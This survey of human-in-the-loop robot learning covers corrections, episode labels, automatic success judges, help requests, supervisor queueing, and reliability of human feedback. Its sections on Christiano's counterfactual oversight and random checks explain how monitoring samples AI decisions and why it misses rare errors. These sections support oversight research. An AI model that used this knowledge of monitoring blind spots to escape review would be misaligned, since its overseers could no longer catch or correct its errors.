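Amin and colleagues used no corrections when training robots to fold T-shirts and shorts. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput (successes per hour) rose by 50% overall. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. They found corrections hard to give on this task because the robot was by then almost as fast as the expert operator.

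Box assembly used both corrections and episode labels. In each round, robots at a factory made 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections. (An appendix calls the 600 "demonstrations", probably by mistake.) Throughput fell after the first round and roughly doubled with the second. The final policy folded and labeled a box within ten minutes about 90% of the time, though it still sometimes failed to stack the box. Espresso making and a wider range of laundry also used both signals. Throughput on both tasks more than doubled, and failures fell by about half.

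These results don't show what the corrections contributed. Assembling a box takes much longer than folding a T-shirt and needs different skills, and Amin and colleagues report no results for a box-assembly policy trained without corrections.

Another experiment is only weak evidence that labels are enough, because it is unclear whether the robot also learned from corrections. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without corrections or additional demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. The team may have collected the corrections but never trained on them, in which case the result would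 be cleaner evidence for labels.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) added a test to the conference version of the paper. When they removed the autonomous attempts and trained only on demonstrations and corrections, the policy did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. They write that the relative usefulness of the two kinds of data depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. This test is also hard to interpret. The policy was trained on less data, and they report elsewhere in the paper that T-shirt folding used no corrections, so it is unclear which corrections the test included.

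Both versions of the paper report attempts rather than hours of human work, so these times are rough estimates. Labelling 300 T-shirt attempts would take 25 minutes at five seconds each, though five seconds is probably too low because the raters judged several aspects of quality, such as the fold and where the robot put the shirt. Watching 360 corrected box attempts would take 60 hours if each lasted the full ten minutes. In both tasks, people also had to reset the scene after each attempt.

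### Large mistakes first, speed later

Physical Intelligence's researchers use demonstrations to introduce a new behaviour. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to help with exploration, because an operator can show the robot something it would not have tried. Labelled practice then improves speed and fine detail, which an operator can hardly demonstrate in the middle of an attempt.

Results from other laboratories fit this division. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), a robot trained with corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 trials across three tasks. After further learning from outcomes, it succeeded in 58 of 60, and its successful attempts were faster on every task.

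Additional corrections also help less as they accumulate. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses corrections to guide a policy whose weights stay fixed. Average success on four tasks was 69% with no corrected episodes, 78.5% with ten per task, 83.5% with twenty and 90.5% with fifty. The first ten episodes added 9.5 percentage points and the last ten added 1.5, so by the end each extra point took about six times as many episodes.

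Corrections can slow a robot down at first. When Zhai and colleagues trained a robot to put a beaker into a refrigerator, one round of corrections raised the success rate from 20% to 35% but lengthened the average attempt from 72 seconds to 89. The policy had learned to recover from its mistakes more than to avoid them. This might also be why box assembly slowed down after one round of RECAP, although Amin and colleagues say only that such a long task needs more data. In Zhai and colleagues' test-tube task, however, one round of corrections shortened attempts from 93 seconds to 83.

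### Comparisons that come close

Nobody seems to have compared corrections with episode labels for equal human time, for example by having one group correct a robot for ten hours and another label its attempts for ten hours, then evaluating both policies on the same test. The closest comparisons hold something other than human time equal.

*SimPT* (2026) trained several methods on the same collection of simulated attempts. Copying the corrections, as in HG-DAgger, gave an average success rate of 82.1% over seven tasks, compared with 76.5% for RECAP and 67.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With so few attempts, RECAP's value function can overfit and make its tags unreliable, so relying on one is risky when data are scarce. Under a more naive way of collecting the data, RECAP scored 66.6%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. But all the methods used existing data, so the experiment does not show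 what a person should spend time collecting.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its method with RECAP's offline training using equal amounts of recovery data, but one dataset came from slips the researchers had provoked and the other from ordinary runs. The paper concludes that neither method has been shown to be better.

Zhai and colleagues held the number of corrections equal and tested what the robots' own attempts could add. They used a model called VLAC-CUT, which estimates from a recording how far the task has progressed at each moment. It cuts the attempt into segments, keeps those that make progress or recover from an error, and drops those that are idle or lead to failure. A success label would not distinguish a clean success from one with five fumbles.

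In each round, both versions started from the same policy and trained on the same 134 to 352 human recoveries. One version also trained on 100 to 334 segments of the robots' own behaviour. The table shows success rates in the last round of each task.

| Task | Start of round | Corrections only | Corrections and selected robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a beaker in a refrigerator | 45% | 60% | 80% |
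| Loading a microplate reader | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Moving four test tubes | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Placing a beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Over all seven rounds, the gain in success was 1.5 to 3 times as large with the robot data, and 2.2 times on average. Unlabelled practice therefore seems to add a lot to a fixed number of corrections. However, the version with robot data also had more data in total, and the success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about twenty trials each. VLAC-CUT also relies on data containing some 375,000 annotations of task progress.

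A better algorithm can also learn more from each correction. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods on three real-robot tasks, with almost 30% less human effort for the same amount of robot interaction.

### Can software supply the labels?

Labels would take almost no human time if a program could judge the attempts. HIL-SERL already uses a classifier for this, but an operator has to record examples for every new task. A general vision-language model can instead use the instruction and the video to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

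Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned such a model on about 52,600 recorded attempts. The model takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the final frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success. A thousand judgements cost about $0.19 in computing and would take a person 83 minutes at five seconds each.

RoboJev's accuracy depends on where the videos come from. The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%. RoboJev scored 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on and 78.2% on robots and laboratories it had not trained on. The original model, without any of the robot training, scored 79.4% on the unfamiliar robots and laboratories. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, scored 93.3% on the familiar robot with only four frames. On two tasks that Chen had kept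 out of the robot training, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and RoboJev scored 92.5%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automatic judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. The judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. None scored above 60% on assembly tasks of that kind. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

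Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output describes the apple as being in the bowl. *OSCAR* (2026) found the opposite tendency in GPT-5, which agreed with the human label on 78 of 100 clips. GPT-5 labeled only a tenth of the failures as successes, but it missed about a third of the successes.

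A good score on one test may not carry over to another. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a score from the probabilities that a general model assigns to possible answers. On 279 attempts, it ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time. In Zhai and colleagues' benchmark, which uses a different measure, it judged the final outcome correctly only 62% of the time. Unbalanced tests can also mislead. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but Navasardyan and colleagues point out that about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures and that the model labels almost every attempt a failure.

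*RoboReward* (2026) found that more accurate automatic rewards led to better policies, and that even small errors could affect learning. The damage depends partly on how good the policy already is. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and a judge correctly labels 77% of both successes and failures, it will label about 21 successes and 8 real failures as failures, so nearly three quarters of its failure labels will be wrong. At 95.2% accuracy, a little under a third will be wrong. This is a problem for RECAP's division of labour, in which labels matter most once the robot has stopped making large mistakes. Chen has not tested RoboJev as a source of training rewards.

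People can't judge some recordings either. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public collections, and 65 were too ambiguous to call. Someone standing beside the robot could, for example, tug on a plug to check whether it was in. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include recordings of force or sound, which might settle some of these cases, but the judges in that test received only images and the instruction.

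## When to consult the human: random checks, takeovers and requests for help

Software can judge some of a robot's decisions, but others need a person, and no one can judge every movement, so a rule has to determine when the person gets involved. Under human gating, which HG-DAgger uses, the person decides when to take over and has to watch the robot constantly. Under robot gating, the robot requests help and the person can do something else in the meantime, but the software has to detect when the robot is in trouble. With random checks, the system randomly selects a small share of the robot's decisions for a person to review. Nobody has to watch the robot and the software doesn't have to detect trouble, but most decisions go unreviewed.

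Human gating requires the same amount of supervision however good the policy becomes. A robot that fails once a day needs as much watching as one that fails every minute, because nobody knows in advance when it will fail. Some methods require even more from the human. *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) penalises a deployed policy at every step where its action differs from an expert's, so the method needs the expert's choice at every step.

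### ThriftyDAgger: two tests for trouble

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request help when its situation is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail.

To measure novelty, they train several copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the human data. The copies output similar actions in familiar states but tend to output different ones in unfamiliar states. Novelty is the variance of the copies' outputs, averaged over the components of the action. For example, the variance is 0.4 if five copies would turn the wrist by 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, and 406 if they would turn it by −20, 5, 10, 25 and 40 degrees.

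A state can also be familiar and still difficult, such as the moment when a robot has to thread a ring over a cylinder. The second test therefore estimates risk:

Risk(s,a) = 1 − Q(s,a)

Here Q is the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. A critic learns it much as in Q-learning, with a target of 1 at the goal and γ times the next state's estimate everywhere else. Discounting makes the estimated risk higher when the robot is farther from the goal, even if it is certain to succeed. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk of about 0.4, the same as a robot with a 60% chance of succeeding immediately.

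The person takes over when either measure passes its threshold. The robot regains control only when the policy's action is close to the person's and the risk is below its median for the states the policy has visited. Because the condition for returning control is stricter, interventions are longer but control switches less often.

Earlier robot-gated methods needed careful manual tuning of such thresholds. In ThriftyDAgger, the user instead sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. The program sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the values recorded so far. With α = 1% and 5,000 visited states, 50 states lie above the novelty threshold and 50 above the risk threshold. The two tests may flag different states, so the total can reach 2%. In a simulated ring-threading task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The budget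 holds only while new states resemble the old ones. If the customer redecorates the kitchen, nearly every state could exceed a threshold based on data from the old kitchen.

On the ring task, all methods started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then practiced for 10,000 steps with help available. ThriftyDAgger's final policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 48 for LazyDAgger, the best earlier robot-gated method. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49.

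However, ThriftyDAgger also collected more human data. In successful training episodes, the person supplied 43.6 actions on average, against 20.3 with HG-DAgger, and this may explain part of its lead. Whether it is less of a burden depends on the cost of interruptions. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues define the burden as

B = C (L + I)

where C is the number of switches to human control, L the time lost in each switch and I the number of actions per intervention. ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions per episode and HG-DAgger 1.49, so by this formula ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if a switch costs more than about 38 steps. But the formula doesn't count the time people spend watching, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

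The novelty test and the risk estimate could both miss the problem with the glass mug. Novelty measures how much the copies of the policy disagree, so it stays low if they all fail to detect the glass and reach for the same point behind it. The risk estimate is reliable only near the states it was trained on, so the novelty test is needed to catch unfamiliar ones.

### One person, three robots and a card game

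The benefit of robot gating is clearer when the person has other work. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots, each threading rings, in sessions of 350 time steps. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Rings threaded |
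|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | no card game | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger increased human performance (measured in card pairs) by 58% and robot performance (measured in rings) by 80% compared with LazyDAgger, the next best method. People who only watched the robots got little more than half as many rings threaded as people who used ThriftyDAgger while playing cards. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. The study was small and used simulated robots, but the differences were large.

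Even with ThriftyDAgger, a person supervising three robots was at the controls for 179 of 350 steps, about half the time. The robots had only just begun to learn, and better policies would need less help, but one person can manage a large group only when the policy is very good.

### Why one person cannot look after twenty robots

Suppose each of twenty robots needs help 5% of the time. Together they need 20 × 5% = 100% of one person's time. One person could keep up only if the requests came one after another, but they come at random. Sometimes three robots get stuck at once and two have to wait. The person can't make up for this when no robot needs help, because nobody can help a robot before it gets stuck.

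Suppose each robot works alone for an average of 19 minutes, then stops and needs an average of one minute of help. A standard queueing model treats both times as random, with exponential distributions.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.7 minutes |
| 15 | 70% | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 87% | 3.1 minutes |
| 30 | 99.5% | 10.1 minutes |

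With twenty robots, each waits three minutes for one minute of help, so it is out of action 18% of the time instead of 5%. The person is still idle 13% of the time. The queue would grow without limit if waiting robots could make further requests. Two people sharing forty robots do somewhat better, with an average wait of 2.1 minutes, because one can help while the other is busy. The model assumes that people switch instantly between robots and never tire, so real waits would be longer. A wait may be harmless for a robot stopped in front of a shelf, but a robot holding a slipping mug may drop it before help arrives.

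### Return on human effort

When several robots need help at once, someone has to choose which to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study this choice for N robots that share one policy and M people who help them. The robots also share what they learn, so help for one can improve them all. To compare rules for assigning people to robots, they define the return on human effort as the expected value of

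(M/N) × (total reward of all robots) / (1 + total human time spent helping)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Suppose two people look after forty robots, which make 800 deliveries with 399 minutes of help. The return is (2/40) × 800/400 = 0.10. Another rule that leads to 600 deliveries with 199 minutes of help scores higher, at 0.15, but a business might prefer the first rule for its extra 200 deliveries.

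The formula also counts only the time people spend helping, so hiring two more people who never help would double the score by raising M from 2 to 4. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing rules with the same number of staff.

Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score at each time step and assigns available people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching. Hoque, Chen and colleagues propose a scoring rule called C.U.R., which assigns people first to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those at risk of failing. Early in training, the rule leaves failed robots idle, because the policy learns nothing from a reset and a weak policy would soon fail again.

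C.U.R. was tested with 100 simulated robots on each of three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. Ten trained programs stood in for the human supervisors. C.U.R. had the highest return on human effort on every task, up to 8.8 times that of other rules. In tests with different numbers of supervisors, a single supervisor could not reset the robots as fast as they failed. On the walking tasks, 25 supervisors did about as well as 50, and the return was highest with ten.

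They then tested the final policies for another 10,000 time steps with no help except resets. The table shows the number of successes.

| Rule used in training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand and cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain first, then resets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger's tests, then resets | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
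| The supervisor program itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Giving help at random, in about the same total amount as under C.U.R., produced the best policy for turning the cube and nearly the best for the humanoid. So a rule that uses people's time efficiently during training does not necessarily collect the most useful data.

In a physical test, four robot arms pushed blocks while two of the researchers helped. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy learned to be uncertain in situations where it didn't need help. The formulation also treats all supervisors as equally skilled, although their skill varies.

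### Asking fewer questions

A robot could also request help based on how well its training is going. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method that requests guidance when performance falls by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. SPARQ then waits before it can make another request, and it stops requesting guidance after a fixed number of requests.

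Muraleedharan and J H tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program giving the feedback. SPARQ used 13.2% of the feedback budget and constant asking used 26.6%, and both reached 100% success. Without feedback, success was 61%. But asking at random also reached 100% and used only 12.6% of the budget. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task being so easy that help is useful at almost any moment, and argue that SPARQ spaces its questions more evenly. The experiment therefore shows that half the questions were unnecessary, but not that SPARQ is a good way to choose which ones to ask. It is also hard to tell from stalled progress which action was wrong.

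In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the program chooses which actions to ask a person about. The robot first explores without any reward and records what it encounters. The program then builds a short list of recorded actions for the person to label good or bad, repeatedly adding the action on which the reward functions still under consideration disagree most. These choices do not depend on earlier answers, so the person can label the whole list in one sitting.

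Kong and Yang prove an upper bound on the number of questions. The bound grows with the length of the episode and with the square of the reward's complexity (for a linear reward, the complexity is roughly the number of features). It also grows as the answers get closer to random. Someone who is right 55% of the time may have to answer 36 times as many questions as someone who is right 80% of the time. The bound does not depend on how complicated the environment is or how good the final policy has to be. Once the estimated chance of a "good" answer is on the correct side of one half for every recorded action, the program has the right reward, and any further improvement comes from the robot's own experience.

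In a small simulation, about 70 selected questions produced as good a policy as about 200 unselected ones. This saves only the person's time, since the robot needs more exploration to reach higher accuracy. Exploring without a reward is easy in a simulation, but in a kitchen the robot could break many dishes.

### Making each correction easier

None of these rules makes the correction itself any easier. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, keep the robot's policy running during a takeover and combine its action with the person's:

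executed action = (1 − α) × human action + α × robot action

The robot's share α is large when the two actions point the same way, the policy is in a familiar situation and the person pushes gently. If the actions agree perfectly, the policy's confidence is 0.9 out of 1 and the person pushes at 20% of full strength, the formula gives the robot 84% of the control. If the person pushes at 80% instead, the robot's share falls below 0.1%. The program calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and changes the shares gradually so that the person can adjust.

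Two of the researchers collected corrections for two tasks on a physical arm. After five rounds of retraining, BlenDAgger's policy scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and put away a can in 70%, compared with 40%. Blended corrections were smoother and closer to the earlier training data, which may be why the policy learned more from them. In a simulated coffee task, a constant half-and-half blend also beat HG-DAgger, but people took 1.15 seconds to get the robot to follow them, compared with 0.2 seconds using the adjustable blend.

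Smith and colleagues then analysed corrections from 14 people with little or no experience of controlling robot arms. With BlenDAgger, participants completed the tasks faster and spent fewer steps intervening. Results for reported workload were inconclusive, and there was evidence that participants did not find the robot smoother. Policies trained on the participants' corrections did better with BlenDAgger in three of four comparisons, but improved less than those trained on the researchers' corrections. The person must decide when to intervene with BlenDAgger, so someone still has to watch the robot.

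### The human in the counterfactual loop

A person can influence every decision without watching any of them if the system can predict what the person would say. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes the following procedure for each decision:

1. The system predicts what the person would tell it to do if it asked.
2. It acts on that prediction.
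3. With a small probability, such as 0.001%, it really does send the decision to the person, along with the relevant context.
4. The person's answer becomes training data for the predictor.

The random draw can come before or after the prediction, as long as the predictor can't anticipate its result. The loop is "counterfactual" because the system usually acts on its prediction of what the person would have said, without asking them.

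Suppose the mug robot finds the glass mug underneath a newspaper. It predicts that the customer would want the newspaper moved first, so it does that. If this decision is randomly selected for review, the customer gets a picture of the scene that evening and can think about it for several minutes, while the robot had to act within a second. Christiano suggests that a group of people could also replace the overseer, since the answer can wait. TAMER also acts on predicted human judgements, but it learns from whatever its trainer happens to react to, while the mug robot learns from randomly selected examples.

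Christiano gives two reasons to keep consulting the person: someone who is never asked may forget how to answer, and the predictor needs data. A predictor with a good model of people may need few examples. From the remark "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict an objection to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker predictor needs more answers directly from people, but many similar machines can share those answers.

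If the predictor is good, any failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would also have made. A poor predictor will miss problems that a person would notice, but it might still be better than a hurried supervisor. To test this, Christiano proposes recording a set of decisions, letting people consider them at length, and comparing how well the machine and a person under time pressure predict what those people conclude.

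### Why random samples stay representative

Takeovers and requests for help give a skewed sample of a robot's mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 150 cause a noisy collision and 50 silently scratch the table. If the customer takes over only after hearing a noise, the training data will include none of the scratches. The scratches will also be missing if the robot requests help only when it is uncertain, but is confident when it scratches the table.

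If every decision has a 1% chance of review, the reviewer sees on average 1.5 collisions and 0.5 scratches a day. These averages are small, but their ratio matches the ratio among all decisions, and the error rate among reviewed decisions is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. If the reviewer finds errors in 2 of the first 100 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. After a month, with 60 errors in 3,000 reviews, the range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.5%.

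Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, points out that ordinary training data can differ from the data a system encounters in use. If the training cases are drawn at random from the system's actual decisions, and the system cannot predict which ones will be drawn, the two do not differ systematically. A system that performs well on the selected cases should then perform equally well, on average, on the rest.

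*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the guarantee holds only if the system's output does not influence the answer used to train it. In the mug example, the customer should say what to do about the newspaper before finding out what the robot did. The guarantee also requires the system to keep learning, because yesterday's sample doesn't cover a mug that the customer bought today. The system may perform badly while it adjusts.

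Reviewing single decisions can also miss problems that only show up in combination. If the robot puts the mugs on the left shelf half the time and on the right shelf the other half, each choice may look fine, but the customer won't know which shelf to check. Reviewing whole days or episodes would reveal this, but each review would take longer, so the human could do fewer of them.

### Errors too rare to find

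Random checks are a poor way to find rare errors. If a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person reviews a random 1% of them, an error that arises once in 100,000 decisions happens about every ten days, but the reviewer sees it only about once in 1,000 days. In a year the robot would make the error about 36 times, and there is a 69% chance that the reviewer would miss it every time. It would take about eight years of reviews to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If only 0.001% of decisions were checked, which is Christiano's illustrative rate, the average wait to catch the error would be a million days.

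A delay before the reviewer finds an error hardly matters if the error leaves a crumb on the table, but it matters if the error leaves a gas burner on, because the customer will discover it long before the reviewer does. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar problem with deliberate searches for inputs that make an AI system behave catastrophically. When such behaviour is extremely rare, finding an example can take a prohibitive amount of computing.

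One option is to pool the reviews from many robots. With 1,000 robots in use, a reviewer would see the error about once a day, but reviewers would still have to check about 100,000 decisions for each occurrence they found. At five seconds per decision, that takes 139 hours.

Christiano's example of the boxes suggests another reply, that the predictor may foresee an objection to an error it has not seen. A robot that has learned what people think about fire may not need a review to learn to turn off the burner. This could well work for dangers that people often talk about, but the random checks cannot confirm this because they almost never include such a case.

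### Checking risky cases more often

A third reply is to check risky decisions more often, for instance those flagged by ThriftyDAgger's two tests. Suppose the tests flag 50 of the 10,000 daily decisions, and 90% of the rare errors are among them. The reviewer checks all 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the other 9,950. That is still 100 reviews a day, but the reviewer now sees a rare error about every 11 days instead of every 1,000. For errors that the tests miss, the wait doubles from 10,000 days to about 20,000, because unflagged decisions get half as many checks.

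The sample is also no longer representative. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 decisions and finds 10 errors among the flagged ones and 1 among the others. The robot's overall error rate is lower than 11%, because flagged decisions are overrepresented in the sample. A predictor trained on these reviews without correcting for this would greatly overestimate how often the reviewer objects, and the robot might become too cautious to be useful.

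The standard correction is to weight each review by one divided by its chance of selection. Every flagged decision was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. Each of the others had a chance of 1 in 199, so it counts 199 times. The estimated error rate is then

(10 × 1 + 1 × 199) / 10,000 = 2.1%

This removes the bias but makes the estimate less stable. If the reviewer had found no errors among the unflagged decisions, the estimate would have been 0.1%, and if the reviewer had found two errors, it would have been 4.1%. In a plain 1% sample, each error would count 100 times instead of 199.

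Weighting works only if every decision has some chance of review. Under pure robot gating, decisions that pass the tests are never reviewed, and weighting can't make up for the missing data. A robot that requests help when its tests detect trouble should therefore also submit a few decisions at random, including ones that look safe, because only those reviews can reveal what the tests miss.

Reviewing a robot's actions afterwards can't undo damage such as a broken mug. When an error would be serious and irreversible, the robot has to stop and ask before it acts. People have to be free to answer, which brings back the problem of requests waiting in a queue. Random checks can then show whether the robot stops often enough.

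Christiano had a grant to work on the counterfactual loop by 2016 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). Two harder problems remain. According to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the system must not cause harm by mispredicting the operator, and operators need a way to oversee decisions too complex for them to reason about unaided. More frequent checks would help with wrong predictions but not with decisions the operator can't judge, because the predictor would learn to reproduce the operator's mistakes.

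## How reliable human feedback is

Any method that learns from a person can also learn the person's mistakes. Someone who corrects a robot may step in too late, steer badly, or react differently to the same behaviour from one day to the next. They may also steer well but in a way that conflicts with what another supervisor taught. No single remedy works for all of these problems, because a late correction can still contain good actions and two supervisors who disagree can both be right.

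### What eight experienced operators did

The human study in *Q-OIL* (November 2026) measured when people take over and how well they steer. Eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They produced about 2,000 trajectories and were in control for about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps.

To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning and used its value functions, Q\* and V\*. The only reward was for success, so Q\*(s,a) is roughly γ raised to the number of steps still needed after action a. A person's action counted as better than the robot's if it had a higher Q\* in the same state. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections met this test, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

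The researchers also calculated how much longer the task would take after a person's action than after the best one:

cost = n(s,a) / n(s,a\*)

Here n is the number of steps to the goal, calculated from Q\*. With γ = 0.99, if the best action has a value of 0.82 and the person's action has a value of 0.53, the goal is 20 steps away after the first and 63 after the second, a ratio of about 3.2. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 83% of the stretches of human control, the robot made slower progress than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended further from the goal than when the person took over.

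These figures may exaggerate how badly people steer. An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to moments near the goal, where taking eight steps instead of two counts as a ratio of 4. Two sensible actions can also have nearly equal values, so small errors in Q\* may change which one scores higher. Q\* is probably least accurate for strategies the reference policy doesn't use, such as grasping an object from the other side. But demonstrations scored much better on the same scale, so taking over a robot in trouble does seem harder than performing the task from the start.

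The study also found that people tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress, when V\* had levelled off or fallen. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. This contradicts the common assumption, used in RLIF's simulated supervisors, that people step in when the robot's next action is clearly worse than their own. The pattern may come partly from the study's protocol, under which participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

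### Stepping in too late

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* uses data from 120 people who supervised a physical robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could push it at any time. They believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it was following fixed plans. The data cover 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

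Many participants waited until the end to correct the robot. A later analysis of the same data found 876 usable corrections in the first 90% of the robot's planned movement, which suggests that about three quarters came in the last tenth. People could have been paying attention and still corrected late, because a slight misalignment is hard to see until the block is close to the hole.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models late interventions by assuming that a person takes over once the robot's accumulated error reaches a threshold. Suppose the mug robot drifts off course and adds one unit of error per second. A focused person with a threshold of 2 takes over after two seconds, and a distracted person with a threshold of 10 takes over after ten. A serious error can reach either threshold immediately.

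Timing also carries information about what the person wants. If the robot is heading for the red hole and someone stops it early, they probably don't want red. The correction-timing study combines this clue with the position and direction of the person's first push:

P(goal | timing, push) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(push | goal)^0.2

Suppose the push alone makes blue 60% likely and red 40%, and a person who wants blue is three times as likely to step in at that moment as a person who wants red. Together, the push and its timing make blue about 82% likely.

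For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, combining the timing of the correction with the push identified the goal significantly better than either clue alone, although the paper plots the improvement without stating its size. When the latest corrections were included, the combination did worse than the push alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal. Knowing when someone stepped in could help a robot respond while the person is still pushing, but most of these corrections came too late for it to help much.

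Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turns each of the 876 earlier corrections into a set of comparisons. One kind assumes that what the person did after taking over was better than what the robot had planned. Another assumes that the situation got steadily worse before the takeover, so each moment was worse than the one before. A network then learns a value V that agrees with these comparisons, using

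P(a is better than b) = Φ( (V(a) − V(b)) / 0.1 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a is worth 0.1 more than b, the model gives an 84% chance that the person prefers it.

The table shows how well the learned values identified the goal and predicted the time left until a takeover. Goal error is the KL divergence between the inferred and target goal distributions, which is zero when they match exactly.

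| Comparisons used in training | Goal error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against robot's plan, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Correction against robot's plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Before the takeover, steadily getting worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the takeover, improving and then getting worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction itself was the better guide to the goal, and the period before it was the better guide to when people step in. Using both gave good results on both tests, though neither result was significantly better than that of the best single kind. The combined method worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. However, training also used the true goals, which a household robot wouldn't know, and Wang did not use the values to train a robot policy.

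### Learning from clumsy corrections

If a correction is only slightly more likely than not to improve on the robot's action, copying it is risky, but it may still show the robot where to explore. The *Q-OIL* algorithm adds a small bonus b to the task reward for each step under human control. The bonus encourages the policy to try what the person did, and the task reward then determines whether the policy keeps doing it.

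A simple bonus would teach the robot to get into trouble. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a rescue of 20 steps is worth 1.8 in bonuses, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. An ordinary critic could pass that value back to the mistake that prompted the rescue. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics with different targets:

task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

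The bonus b is zero when the robot is in control. Both targets take the value of the next step from the task critic, which never includes a bonus, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. The policy follows the optimistic critic and weakly imitates the corrections. Bonuses become rarer as takeovers become rarer.

The researchers used this method to improve a pretrained VLA on two tasks that need both arms. They compared it with the same algorithm without the bonus, which is a standard mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts with the bonus and 30% without it, though each method had only ten attempts. During training on the bottle task, a person controlled 18% of steps with the bonus and 25% without it. On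 the pouring task, a person controlled 11% of steps with the bonus and 24% without it.

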